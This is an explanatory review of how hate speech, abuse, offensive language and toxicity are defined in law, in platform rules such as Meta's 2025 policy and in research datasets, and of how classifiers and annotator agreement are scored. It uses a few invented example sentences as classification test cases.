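# Hate speech and toxicity: how they are defined, annotated and told apart across languages

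## What hate speech, abuse, offensive language and toxicity mean

Hate speech is abuse aimed at people because of a characteristic such as their race, religion, sex or disability. Lawyers and platform companies call these protected characteristics, and a group that shares one is a protected group, although the list varies between laws and platforms. Abuse is a wider category that includes hate speech and attacks on any other target. Offensive language is language that many readers would object to, including swearing and insults, whether or not it attacks a protected group. Jigsaw, a Google company, defined toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Other writers use the word loosely to cover hate speech, abuse and offensive language as well.

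The differences matter in practice because social media companies receive far more posts than their staff can read, so they rely on classifiers, programs that give each text a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Developers train and test classifiers on posts already labelled by people called annotators, so the programs' labels reflect what the annotators took the terms to mean. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* acknowledges that international law has no universal definition of hate speech, and Banko, MacKeen and Ray (2020), in *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content*, complained that the makers of research datasets had not agreed on one either.

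### The questions on which a definition turns

Most of the disagreement is about who the target is, what the speaker does to the target, and whether to judge by the speaker's intent, the effect on readers or the choice of words.

Hate speech differs from other abuse in its target. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, contrast it with personal attacks, which target an individual for reasons that need not involve identity, and with cyberbullying, in which someone repeatedly torments a victim who cannot fight back. An attack can also target an idea. Banko and colleagues, who built their typology from platform rules, a human rights treaty and civil society proposals, count an attack on the people who practise a religion as an "identity attack" but exclude an attack on the religion itself. They acknowledge that a speaker may name an organisation and mean its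 members, but they keep the distinction so that a first version of the typology is workable.

Definitions set their thresholds at different points on a scale that runs from calls for violence, through slurs and comparisons with animals, to unflattering stereotypes. Banko and colleagues put claims that one group is superior to another in their severe class, along with calls for harm, and put stereotypes in a separate, milder class.

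Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, compared dictionary and research definitions of "abusive" and "offensive". Definitions of abusive language emphasize the speaker's intent, with words like "insulting" and "hurtful", while definitions of offensive language emphasize profanity and how the receiver feels. An annotator who has only the text of a post has to guess at both the intent and the feeling. Banko and colleagues advise against definitions built on phrases like "would make you leave a conversation" because different annotators will read them differently.

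Wording is much easier to check, and it is enough to identify much offensive language. Caselli and colleagues examined 4,400 tweets that a well-known dataset labelled offensive and found that 2,901 contained a profanity or a slur, while the other third contained neither.

The categories do not fit neatly inside each other. Yin and Zubiaga treat offensive language as the broadest and place hate speech within both offensive and abusive language, but it is easy to invent sentences that fit this arrangement poorly.

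| Sentence | Hate speech | Abuse | Offensive | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Damn, I left the bloody oven on again." | No | No | Mildly, to some | Unlikely |
| "You're an idiot, Mark." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Our politicians are lazy, useless crooks." | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| "With respect, people of that faith are inferior to the rest of us." | Yes | Yes | By content, not by wording | Disputable |
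| "It is shameful to call people of that faith inferior." | No | No | No | No |
| "That faith's teaching about the soul makes no sense." | No | No | To some believers | Unlikely |

The oven sentence only just counts as offensive language, and it attacks nobody. The polite sentence about "people of that faith" is hate speech, though it contains no rude words. It is also offensive if the test is whether a reader objects to the content, but not if the test is a list of swear words. Hate speech is therefore a subset of offensive language only if "offensive" is defined by readers' objections rather than by vocabulary.

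The sentence about politicians is easy to classify because few lists of protected characteristics include occupation. Changing it to "women politicians are useless" brings in sex and moves it closer to hate speech. The reply that condemns the claim of inferiority is an example of contrastive non-hate, text that shares words with hate speech but is not hateful. Banko and colleagues exclude such reports of other people's speech from their identity-attack class, along with slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. A program that classifies text by its words alone will tend to misclassify both.

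Researchers disagree about which of these terms include the others. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) collects definitions from 23 papers and records how each paper relates the terms. One research team treated toxicity as a type of offensive speech, another treated offensive language as a type of toxicity, and a third used "offensive" and "abusive" as synonyms. The first two positions can both hold only if toxicity and offensiveness are the same thing, which the definitions do not support. Definitions of a single term also vary. One paper defines an abusive tweet as one "sounding dangerous", while the organisers of a German competition reserved "abusive" for judging a person as the representative of a despised group, which is close to what most people would call hate speech. Pachinger and colleagues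 did not carry out a systematic review, and some of the relations they extracted rest on passing remarks, but the contradictions are too clear to be explained by those limitations.

### Official definitions

Governments and international bodies have written their own definitions for other purposes. The polite claim that a religious group is inferior is a useful test of those definitions too.

The broadest definition comes from the 2019 UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech. It covers any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them, on the basis of who they are. The list of characteristics is open, naming religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender, then adding "or other identity factor". The definition requires no intent and no call to action, so a claim that a group is inferior on one of these grounds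 counts as hate speech. The plan does not create an offence. According to the Universal Rights Group's *The UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech*, the Secretary-General issued it when negotiations between governments had stalled.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted a definition nearly as wide in Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)16, published as *Combating Hate Speech* (2022). It includes expression that incites, promotes, spreads or justifies violence, hatred or discrimination against people, or that "denigrates" them, because of real or attributed characteristics such as language, age, disability, gender identity and sexual orientation. Although the recommendation is non-binding, Bulgaria reserved the right not to comply with the chapter containing the definition, because its Constitutional Court had found the term "gender identity"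 incompatible with the country's legal order.

The Council of Europe defines hate speech broadly and asks governments to grade it by severity. Criminal law is a last resort for the most serious expressions, and civil or administrative law deals with less severe ones. Some expression is "offensive or harmful" but not severe enough for governments to restrict legitimately, and they should answer it with education or counter-speech. To decide the level, authorities should weigh the content together with the political context, the speaker's intent and status, the size of the audience, the likelihood of harm and the characteristics of the targeted group. The polite claim meets the definition because it denigrates a religious group, but the appropriate response depends on who said it, where, and to whom. "Offensive" here marks a level of severity below the reach of the law, whereas much computing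 research uses it as the umbrella term.

European Union criminal law sets a much higher threshold. *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (Council of the European Union, 2008) requires member states to punish intentional public incitement to violence or hatred against a group, or a member of one, "defined by reference to race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin". The list omits sex, disability and sexual orientation. The maximum sentence must be at least between one and three years in prison. States may choose to punish only conduct that is likely to disturb public order or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. The decision also covers condoning, denying or grossly trivialising genocide in a manner likely to incite violence or hatred. Someone who politely calls a religious group inferior has probably not committed the offence, because disparagement falls short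 of incitement, though a prosecutor might argue otherwise.

The United States has no general offence of hate speech. The First Amendment protects hateful opinions along with others, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the authorities can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. They can still punish genuine threats, whoever the target is. According to the Universal Rights Group, the American representative endorsed the UN's plan at its launch but stressed that it should not seek to limit freedom of speech.

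The same sentence is therefore hate speech for the UN and the Council of Europe, probably not a crime under the EU's common minimum standard, and protected opinion in the United States. An annotator told only to "label hate speech" could follow any of these standards.

### A platform changes its definition

Platforms write their own rules, which can prohibit more speech than the law does. According to The Future of Free Speech (2023), Facebook's first published standards implied that "singling out" people on the basis of nine characteristics was enough to count as hate speech. That threshold is far lower than in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN treaty that requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred amounting to incitement. A year later, Facebook changed the test to "attacks".

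In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, loosened its "hate speech" policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". Meta's *Hateful conduct* still prohibits direct attacks on people, "rather than concepts or institutions", on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. Meta changed the list of things that count as an attack.

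Meta's earlier rules banned statements that one protected group is better or worse than another, such as "I believe that males are superior to females", and expressions of hate or dismissal, such as saying "I can't stand" a group. The current rules list neither. They still forbid insults about character, stupidity or worthlessness and unsupported comparisons of groups' inherent intellectual capacity, but they now allow users to allege mental illness or abnormality on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. A general claim that people of some faith are inferior clearly broke the old rules, but under the current ones a moderator has to decide whether it is a forbidden insult.

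The Star's *Campaigners fear spike in hate speech as Meta lifts restrictions* (2025) listed other deletions, including the bans on calling women household objects, transgender people "it" and Black people farm equipment. But the comparison of Black people to farm equipment appears in Meta's current text, under harmful stereotypes.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, defended the change by arguing that the old rules restricted ordinary political argument about immigration and gender. He wrote that people could say things on television or in Congress that they could not say on Meta's platforms. The company also said that its systems made too many mistakes. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation that welcomed the changes, reports that Meta believed 10–20% of its millions of daily removals were errors. Some of those errors affected contrastive non-hate. The Jerusalem Post's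 *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that Meta's policy director, Benjamin Good, told an Australian Royal Commission about hearing from Jewish users whose posts against antisemitism the company's systems had taken down.

Critics replied that the exemptions favour speech against particular groups. Sarah Kate Ellis, president of the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD, said that removing industry-standard hate speech policies made the platforms unsafe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation at first welcomed the admission that automated moderation made mistakes, some of which had censored LGBTQ+ content. It later joined a campaign to reverse the new rules and argued that they allow dehumanising statements about vulnerable groups and risk increasing discrimination. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Oversight Board, which reviews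 Meta's moderation decisions, found that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had published nothing about any prior human rights assessment. In the same decisions, a majority of the board allowed two posts that misgendered identifiable transgender people to stay up. The majority accepted that many would find the posts offensive but judged that they would not incite likely and imminent violence or discrimination.

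Both sides understate how hard it is to tell whether the new wording produced more hate speech. Meta removed 5.8 million items from Facebook as hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a 79% fall that Good said he could not explain. But at the same time, Meta stopped searching automatically for most violations and began relying on users to report them, so the fall cannot be attributed to the definition alone. The figures also count only removals, so they are a poor measure of how much hate speech people posted.

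The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, directly examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and the six months after Meta's rule change (The Star's *Watchdog*, 2026). Hateful comments quadrupled, according to *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026). Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600. This is better evidence, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effects of a new presidency and a more heated Congress.

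The counts also came from language models, which were about 79% accurate after manual checks, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Accuracy is not very informative when the thing sought is rare. Threats make up roughly one comment in 850, so a program that never found any would be right on 99.9% of the comments. For this reason, researchers mostly report other measures.

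### How researchers score classifiers and annotators

Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are hateful according to the gold labels, the labels treated as correct. A classifier flags 60 comments, and 30 of them are hateful.

Precision is the share of flagged comments that deserved it: 30 out of 60, or 0.50. Recall is the share of hateful comments that the classifier found: 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Low precision means that innocent posts come down, and low recall means that hate stays up. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

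F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 ÷ 1.10, or about 0.55. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. The classifier in this example has an accuracy of 95%, the same as a program that flagged nothing.

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. The classifier labels 940 comments as not hateful and is right about 920 of them, out of 950 that are truly not hateful, so its F1 for that class is about 0.97. Its F1 for the hateful class is 0.55, which gives a macro F1 of (0.55 + 0.97) ÷ 2, or 0.76. The program that flags nothing scores 0 on the hateful class and 0.97 on the other, for a macro F1 of 0.49. Macro F1 gives both classes equal weight however rare one of them is, but a high score on the easier class can still raise the average enough to obscure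 a poor score on the hateful class.

Caselli and colleagues built a detector that flagged any tweet containing one of 861 strongly offensive words, and tested it on the dataset mentioned above. Its macro F1 was 0.722. The best system in a 2019 competition on the same data, a fine-tuned neural language model, scored 0.828. For the offensive class alone, the word list had a precision of 0.629 and a recall of 0.558, giving an F1 of only 0.59.

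Some classifiers give each comment a score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the cutoff above which a comment counts as hateful. Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well such a classifier ranks hateful comments above the rest. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of comments that are hateful, which is 0.05 in the example.

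All these measures take the gold labels for granted. To find out whether annotators agree on the labels in the first place, researchers compute inter-annotator agreement and usually correct it for chance, because two people who both answer "not hateful" nearly every time will agree often without sharing any idea of hate speech. The correction is:

agreement = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

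Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comments and each marks 10 as hateful. If they agree on 5 hateful comments and 85 non-hateful ones, their observed agreement is 0.90. By chance alone, they would both say "hateful" in 0.10 × 0.10 of cases and both say "not hateful" in 0.90 × 0.90, a total of 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but handles any number of annotators and missing labels.

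Klaus Krippendorff suggested agreement of 0.80 as the desirable minimum for reliable annotation and 0.667 as the lowest conceivable limit. Banko and colleagues list results above and below these thresholds: a kappa of 0.84 for a dataset of racist and sexist tweets with an eleven-point definition, an alpha of 0.45 for Jigsaw's toxicity data, and at best 0.3 in a study that gave annotators Twitter's own definition of hate speech. They credit the detailed criteria for the high score, which is plausible, but the three projects also differed in their texts, annotators and choice of statistic. High agreement shows only that annotators applied a rule in the same way. Two annotators using the same list of swear words would agree perfectly but miss every politely worded claim that a group is inferior.

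## How datasets turn the concepts into labels

To build a hate speech dataset, researchers choose a definition, turn it into a set of labels, collect texts and ask annotators to label them. Turning a concept into labels is called operationalisation. Two teams that start from the same definition can still produce incompatible data if they choose different labels or collect different texts.

Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed the definitions used in 135 datasets covering 36 languages, including datasets of abusive and offensive language. Of these datasets, 23 (17%) had no reported definition, 71 (53%) used an earlier one and 41 (30%) used one written by their makers. About 60% of the reported definitions specified the basis of the hatred, such as race or religion, 47% listed subtypes and 36% mentioned intent. When a paper gives no definition, later users cannot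 tell what the labels mean, even though the annotators may have worked from one.

### Forms of label scheme

In the simplest scheme, annotators answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is hateful. Wang and colleagues counted 34 datasets of this kind. A binary label is easy to use, but it gives a death threat and an unflattering stereotype the same value.

Another 24 datasets had several mutually exclusive classes, so each text got exactly one label. This works badly when a text belongs in two classes. If the choices are "racist", "sexist" and "neither", an annotator can label an insult aimed at Black women as racist or sexist, but not both. A multi-label scheme avoids the problem by letting annotators apply every label that fits, but only four datasets used a flat scheme of that kind.

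The most common form, used in 54 datasets, was a hierarchy in which annotators answer a general question and then more specific ones. The general question was binary in 43 of these datasets. A mistake on the general question affects all the later ones. For example, if an annotator marks a politely worded claim that a group is inferior as not offensive, nobody records whom it targets.

Seven datasets used parallel schemes, in which annotators answer several independent questions about the same text. For *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019), for example, annotators recorded how direct a tweet was, what kind of hostility it contained, which characteristic and group it targeted, and the sentiment.

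### One sentence in five datasets

Five English-language datasets from 2016 to 2019 show how much these choices matter. A useful test case is the polite sentence from the previous section, "With respect, people of that faith are inferior to the rest of us."

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, labelled 16,914 tweets as racist, sexist or neither. They wrote eleven criteria, partly by inverting a list of white people's privileges. A tweet meets them if, for example, it uses a racial or sexist slur, negatively stereotypes a minority, defends xenophobia or criticises a minority "without a well founded argument". The criteria are unusually concrete, although an annotator has to judge the quality of an argument to apply the last example. Waseem and Hovy also mix up their terms, introducing the list as a way to identify hate speech but heading it "A tweet is offensive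 if".

Banko and colleagues credited this dataset's kappa of 0.84 to detailed criteria. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because the two researchers labelled the tweets themselves and then asked an outside annotator to review the labels. It is easier to leave an existing label alone than to arrive at the same one independently. Sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements. One tweet told a female contestant on an Australian cooking show that everyone else had "fought hard too". The researchers called it sexist because it singled out a woman, but the reviewer read it as a remark about effort.

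Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, set out to separate hate speech from swearing. Crowdworkers labelled each of 24,802 tweets as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. Their definition of hate speech covers language that expresses hatred of a particular group or is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members. It lists no protected characteristics, so a literal reader could apply it to "Our politicians are lazy, useless crooks."

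By majority vote, the crowdworkers labelled only 5% of the tweets as hate speech and 76% as "offensive". They tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but derogatory words for women as only offensive, although the definition does not exclude women. Davidson and colleagues also found mistakes, such as a tweet protesting against a sports team's racist name that was labelled as hate speech and a tweet about "subhuman trash" that was not.

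The difficulty carried over to their classifier. Its overall F1 was 0.90, but for hate speech alone its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51.

In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) tested their labels before using them. They began with seven labels: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. Five crowdworkers labelled each of 300 tweets, and could choose several types of inappropriate speech for the same tweet. The workers agreed that 88 tweets were inappropriate, and the researchers sent these to a larger group, usually about 20 people per tweet. Most of the time, this larger group disagreed about the type of inappropriate speech.

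In one annotation round run by Founta and colleagues, votes for "offensive" and "abusive" had a correlation of 0.32, the highest of any pair of labels. Votes for "hateful" had no significant correlation with votes for any other label. Workers rarely chose "cyberbullying", which typically involves repetition that a single tweet can't show. Founta and colleagues therefore dropped cyberbullying and merged offensive, abusive and aggressive into one class. They tried all three names, got similar results and kept "abusive". In the final annotation, workers labelled 80,000 tweets as abusive, hateful, normal or spam.

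The experiment often serves as a model for choosing labels, but its result depends on the definitions the workers read. It defined offensive language as "profanity, strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language" used to insult a target, and abusive language as "any strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language using profanity". Workers could hardly have told these definitions apart, so the result is weaker evidence that people would confuse the two concepts under better definitions.

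The Offensive Language Identification Dataset, or OLID, labels tweets at three levels. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, asked crowdworkers whether a tweet was offensive, counting any profanity as offensive. If it was, the workers decided whether it was a targeted insult or threat. If it was targeted, they decided whether the target was an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation. OLID contains 14,100 tweets, and the 4,400 offensive tweets that Caselli and colleagues examined come from its training portion. Its use spread quickly through a competition in which about 800 teams signed up and 115 submitted results (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 6*).

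OLID has no hate speech label, and its "group" class is a poor substitute, although OLID's makers remark that many insults in that class correspond to what people commonly call hate speech. The definition of a group includes political affiliation and any "other common characteristic", so the sentence about politicians belongs in the class. The class also leaves out racist insults to a named person, which go into the "individual" class. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) dropped political affiliation from the definition but kept the "other common characteristic" clause, so insults to a party's voters still fit.

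The Jigsaw Wikipedia comments have six labels that can overlap: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack (also called identity hate). According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, each label is 1 if a majority of annotators assigned it and 0 otherwise. The collection has 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The catalogue cites *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) for the data, although that paper is about personal attacks, a narrower concept than toxicity.

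The test sentence is invented, so the labels below are those the written rules would give it. The last column shows whether the researchers' method of collecting texts would probably have found the sentence.

| Dataset | Labels | Label for the polite sentence | Likely to be in the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism, sexism or neither | Racism if the faith is a minority's, otherwise probably neither | No, it contains no search term |
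| Davidson and colleagues | Hate speech, offensive or neither | Hate speech | No, it contains no listed slur |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive, hateful, normal or spam | Hateful | Yes, in the random part |
| OLID | Three levels | Offensive, targeted, group | Only if it replied to a chosen news account or Twitter had flagged it |
| Jigsaw comments | Six overlapping labels | Identity attack, probably also toxic and insult | Unclear |

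Calling the sentence about a faith "racism" uses the word more broadly than usual, but Waseem and Hovy had no other label for religious hatred, and many of the tweets they labelled racist were about Islam and Judaism. In OLID, the sentence gets exactly the same labels as the one about politicians. In the Jigsaw data, both sentences could be labelled toxic and insulting, but only the one about a faith is an identity attack.

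### How the choice of texts changes the labels

Hateful posts are rare enough that a random sample wastes most of the annotators' time. Founta and colleagues estimated that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. Researchers therefore collect texts where they expect to find abuse. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 73 of the 135 datasets used keyword searches, 26 collected messages sent to particular accounts or pages, and 25 collected messages from particular users. Many combined several methods.

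Each method leaves its own pattern in the data, and a classifier can learn the pattern instead of the concept. Waseem and Hovy searched for phrases such as "islam terrorism" and for the hashtag of the cooking show. All 1,972 of their racist tweets came from nine users. They trained a classifier on sequences of letters, and nearly all of its twenty strongest signals for racism were fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim". Such a classifier may be detecting a topic or nine people's writing habits. Splitting the data so that no author's tweets appear in both the training and test sets would expose the problem. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, cite a study in which separating authors lowered performance.

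Davidson and colleagues searched for tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. The list included "bird" and "charlie", so the search returned harmless tweets, and it missed hateful tweets that contained no listed term. Half of the tweets in OLID came from searches for political keywords. Annotators labelled 38% of the tweets retrieved with "liberals" as offensive, compared with 23% of those retrieved with "conservatives". A model trained on these tweets could learn to associate "liberals" with the offensive label, even though the word is not an insult in itself.

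Founta and colleagues limited the distortion by drawing 70,000 of their 80,000 tweets at random. They chose the other 10,000 because an automatic tool rated them strongly negative and they contained at least one offensive word. About 4% of the labels in the random part were abusive or hateful, compared with almost half in the selected part. The mixture gives researchers enough abuse to study, but its overall rate of abuse can't be taken as the rate for Twitter or for the selected tweets.

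Searching for slurs also makes hate speech look more profane than it is. For *THOS*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2023) instead searched for countries, religions and ethnic groups, often after phrases such as "all of the" or "most of the". Experts then independently labelled whether each of 8,282 tweets promoted hatred and whether it contained swear words. Of the 3,401 hateful tweets, 1,878 (55%) contained no swear words, and 933 of the 2,456 tweets with swear words were not hateful.

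That 55% is not an estimate for Twitter as a whole, because searching for generalisations about groups tends to find calm prejudice, just as searching for slurs tends to find swearing. *THOS* also counts hatred of individuals for any reason as hate, so some of the tweets would be abuse but not hate speech in the stricter sense. The result still shows how much a word list can miss, and it illustrates an advantage of independent labels. In the data of Davidson and colleagues, a tweet cannot be labelled both hate speech and offensive, so nobody can use the labels to count how often the two occur together.

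### Whether labels with the same name match

Fortuna and colleagues tested whether the categories of six English datasets were compatible. Three were the Waseem and Hovy dataset, the dataset by Davidson and colleagues, and the Jigsaw comments. The other three were AMI, from an Italian competition, with 4,000 tweets labeled for misogyny; HatEval, with 9,000 tweets about immigrants and women; and TRAC, with 12,000 Facebook posts labeled for open and covert aggression.

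They first mapped the labels to standard names.

| Dataset | Original label | Standard name |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | Misogyny-sexism |
| | Racism | Racism |
| | Either of these | Hate speech |
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate speech | Hate speech |
| | Offensive | Offensive |
| | Either of these | Toxicity |
| AMI | Misogynous | Misogyny-sexism |
| HatEval | Hate speech | Hate speech |
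| | Aggression | Aggressive hate speech |
| TRAC | Overt or covert aggression | Aggression |
| Jigsaw comments | Toxic | Toxicity |
| | Identity hate | Hate speech |
| | Severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult | Unchanged |

Some of these decisions were debatable. The researchers kept "aggression" in HatEval separate from "aggression" in TRAC because in HatEval it is a kind of hate speech, while in TRAC it covers satire and rhetorical questions aimed at anyone. They labelled the combined offensive and hateful tweets of Davidson and colleagues "toxicity", but acknowledged that "aggression" or "abuse" would also have been suitable.

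Next they compared the texts behind the labels. A word vector is a list of numbers, here 300 of them, that a program computes so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Fortuna and colleagues averaged the vectors of the words in each message, and then averaged the messages in each category to get the category's centroid. If a category contains n messages with vectors v₁ to vₙ, its centroid is:

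c = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) ÷ n

They measured how close two centroids a and b were by the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Categories are close together if their messages use similar vocabulary on average.

Davidson and colleagues' "hate speech" label was close to Jigsaw's "identity hate" and HatEval's "hate speech", but further from Waseem and Hovy's "hate speech", "racism" and "sexism". Waseem and Hovy's "sexism" label was closer to Jigsaw's "toxicity" than to AMI's "misogyny", although their definition of sexism is nearly interchangeable with AMI's definition of misogyny. The umbrella categories matched least well. The centroids of Jigsaw's "toxicity" and TRAC's "aggression" were far apart, although both labels are supposed to cover harmful language in general.

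This is good evidence that researchers should not pool these categories based on their names alone. It shows less clearly why the categories differ, because averages of word vectors reflect topics and platforms as well as definitions. Wikipedia editors arguing about articles use different words from Facebook users arguing about politics. Even two teams with identical definitions could get distant centroids if one searched for tweets about Islam and the other for tweets about women.

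The same caution applies to the finding on uniformity, which Fortuna and colleagues measured by the average distance between messages in a category. The racism category in Waseem and Hovy's dataset was the most uniform, and the hate speech category in Davidson and colleagues' dataset was one of the most varied. Fortuna and colleagues took uniformity as a sign that a category was well defined, but the racist tweets came from nine users writing mainly about one religion and would be uniform under almost any definition.

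The Jigsaw labels were inconsistent with one another. The instructions for the competition that used them presented insults, threats, obscenity and identity hate as types of toxicity, so a comment with any of these labels should also have been labelled toxic. Fortuna and colleagues found 317 obscene comments, 301 insults, 54 cases of identity hate and 22 threats that were not. These are small numbers in a set of 159,571 comments, but majority voting cannot explain them. If every annotator who marked a comment as an insult had also marked it as toxic, a majority for "insult" would guarantee a majority for "toxic". Assuming the same people answered both questions, at least some annotators must have thought that a comment could be an insult or an attack on someone's identity without being toxic.

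In a second experiment, Fortuna and colleagues ran the datasets through Perspective, Jigsaw's service for scoring the toxicity of comments. For each category, they measured how well the toxicity classifier distinguished messages with that label from the dataset's harmless messages. F1 was highest for toxicity and offensive language, followed by obscenity, insult, misogyny-sexism and hate speech. It was lowest for aggression, racism, severe toxicity and threats.

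Results for the same category also varied between datasets. For hate speech, F1 was higher on Davidson and colleagues' dataset than on HatEval, and lower still on the Jigsaw comments. For the broad categories, it was again highest on Davidson and colleagues' dataset, lower on Jigsaw's toxic comments and lowest on TRAC's aggression, where the classifier had more trouble with covert than with overt aggression.

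Perspective, Jigsaw's classifier, scores higher on other people's labels than on Jigsaw's own partly because F1 depends on how common harmful texts are in a dataset. Suppose that a classifier finds 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 83% of the texts are harmful, roughly the share in the data of Davidson and colleagues, its F1 is 0.88. If 10% are harmful, as in the Jigsaw comments, its F1 is 0.71, and for a category that makes up 0.3% of the texts it is only 0.09, although the classifier's error rates are the same in all three cases. Low scores for rare categories such as threats are therefore weak evidence that Perspective failed to recognise them.

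The poor result for racism is harder to dismiss. Word choice explains it better than rarity does, since racist tweets were not dramatically rarer than sexist ones in Waseem and Hovy's data. The words most typical of the racist tweets were ordinary terms for discussing Islam, whereas the signals for sexism included a sexist slur. A system trained to detect rudeness would be likely to miss hostility expressed in neutral vocabulary.

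### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Researchers usually train a classifier on most of a dataset and test it on the rest. Because both parts share the same definition, search terms and annotators, the test cannot show whether the classifier has learned anything that applies beyond that dataset. Cross-dataset testing, which uses texts from a different dataset, is harder.

Yin and Zubiaga reviewed studies, up to early 2021, that tested classifiers on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues found that neural networks that had done well on their own data lost more than 30 points of macro F1 on another Twitter dataset. In 2020, Arango and colleagues found drops of around 30 points for two systems that had been among the best on Waseem and Hovy's data. They also found errors that had inflated the original scores. One system's developers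 had used the test texts when preparing its input. The other's had duplicated examples before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could appear in both the training and test sets. Swamy and colleagues measured losses of between 2 and 30 points across four datasets with BERT, a language model that researchers then adapted to many classification tasks.

Some of the loss would remain even if the classifier had learned its labels perfectly, because datasets define those labels differently. For example, Davidson and colleagues wrote their guidelines so that a tweet quoting a rap lyric with a derogatory word for women would stay out of the hate class. Read literally, the criteria of Waseem and Hovy cover any tweet that uses a sexist slur, including this one. A classifier that followed one rule perfectly would therefore be scored as wrong on such a tweet under the other.

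Sampling also matters, but the studies that Yin and Zubiaga reviewed disagree about how. Swamy and colleagues concluded that training data with a larger share of abusive posts transferred better. Wiegand and colleagues found that the Jigsaw comments and the tweets of Founta and colleagues transferred best despite having the smallest shares of abusive posts, which they attributed to explicit wording and less biased sampling. Models trained on either of those datasets, or on a similar third one, scored above 70 on the other two, while other pairings scored around 60 or less. The datasets differ in definition, platform, annotators and sampling, so these comparisons cannot isolate a cause. A cleaner experiment would have two groups label the same texts under different definitions.

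Transfer between datasets does not always reduce performance. A BERT model that Caselli and colleagues trained on their own abuse data did better on HatEval than one trained on HatEval. They attributed this to careful annotation and a larger dataset, which suggests that good labels from another dataset can be more useful than noisy labels from the dataset being tested.

These results come from older models that had to infer the meaning of "hateful" from labelled examples. A current language model can read a definition in its instructions, but anyone who scores it against an old dataset still has to check whether the gold labels follow that definition. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025) reviews 140 publications and still finds no common understanding of the various kinds of toxic content. It recommends adding data from other sources when the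 definitions and content are similar, and cites earlier work on YouTube comments in which this improved a classifier. The similarity of the definitions needs checking because datasets can use the same label name for different concepts.

### One shared definition or many

An obvious remedy is for everyone to use the same definitions. Poletto and colleagues, who reviewed 64 datasets in 2021, called for shared frameworks and common benchmarks. Fortuna and colleagues similarly recommended that researchers write definitions as explicit as those of Waseem and Hovy or HatEval, avoid inventing new names for existing concepts, and show how any new category relates to the old ones. Shared definitions would let researchers combine small datasets and compare results, and would save each team from starting again.

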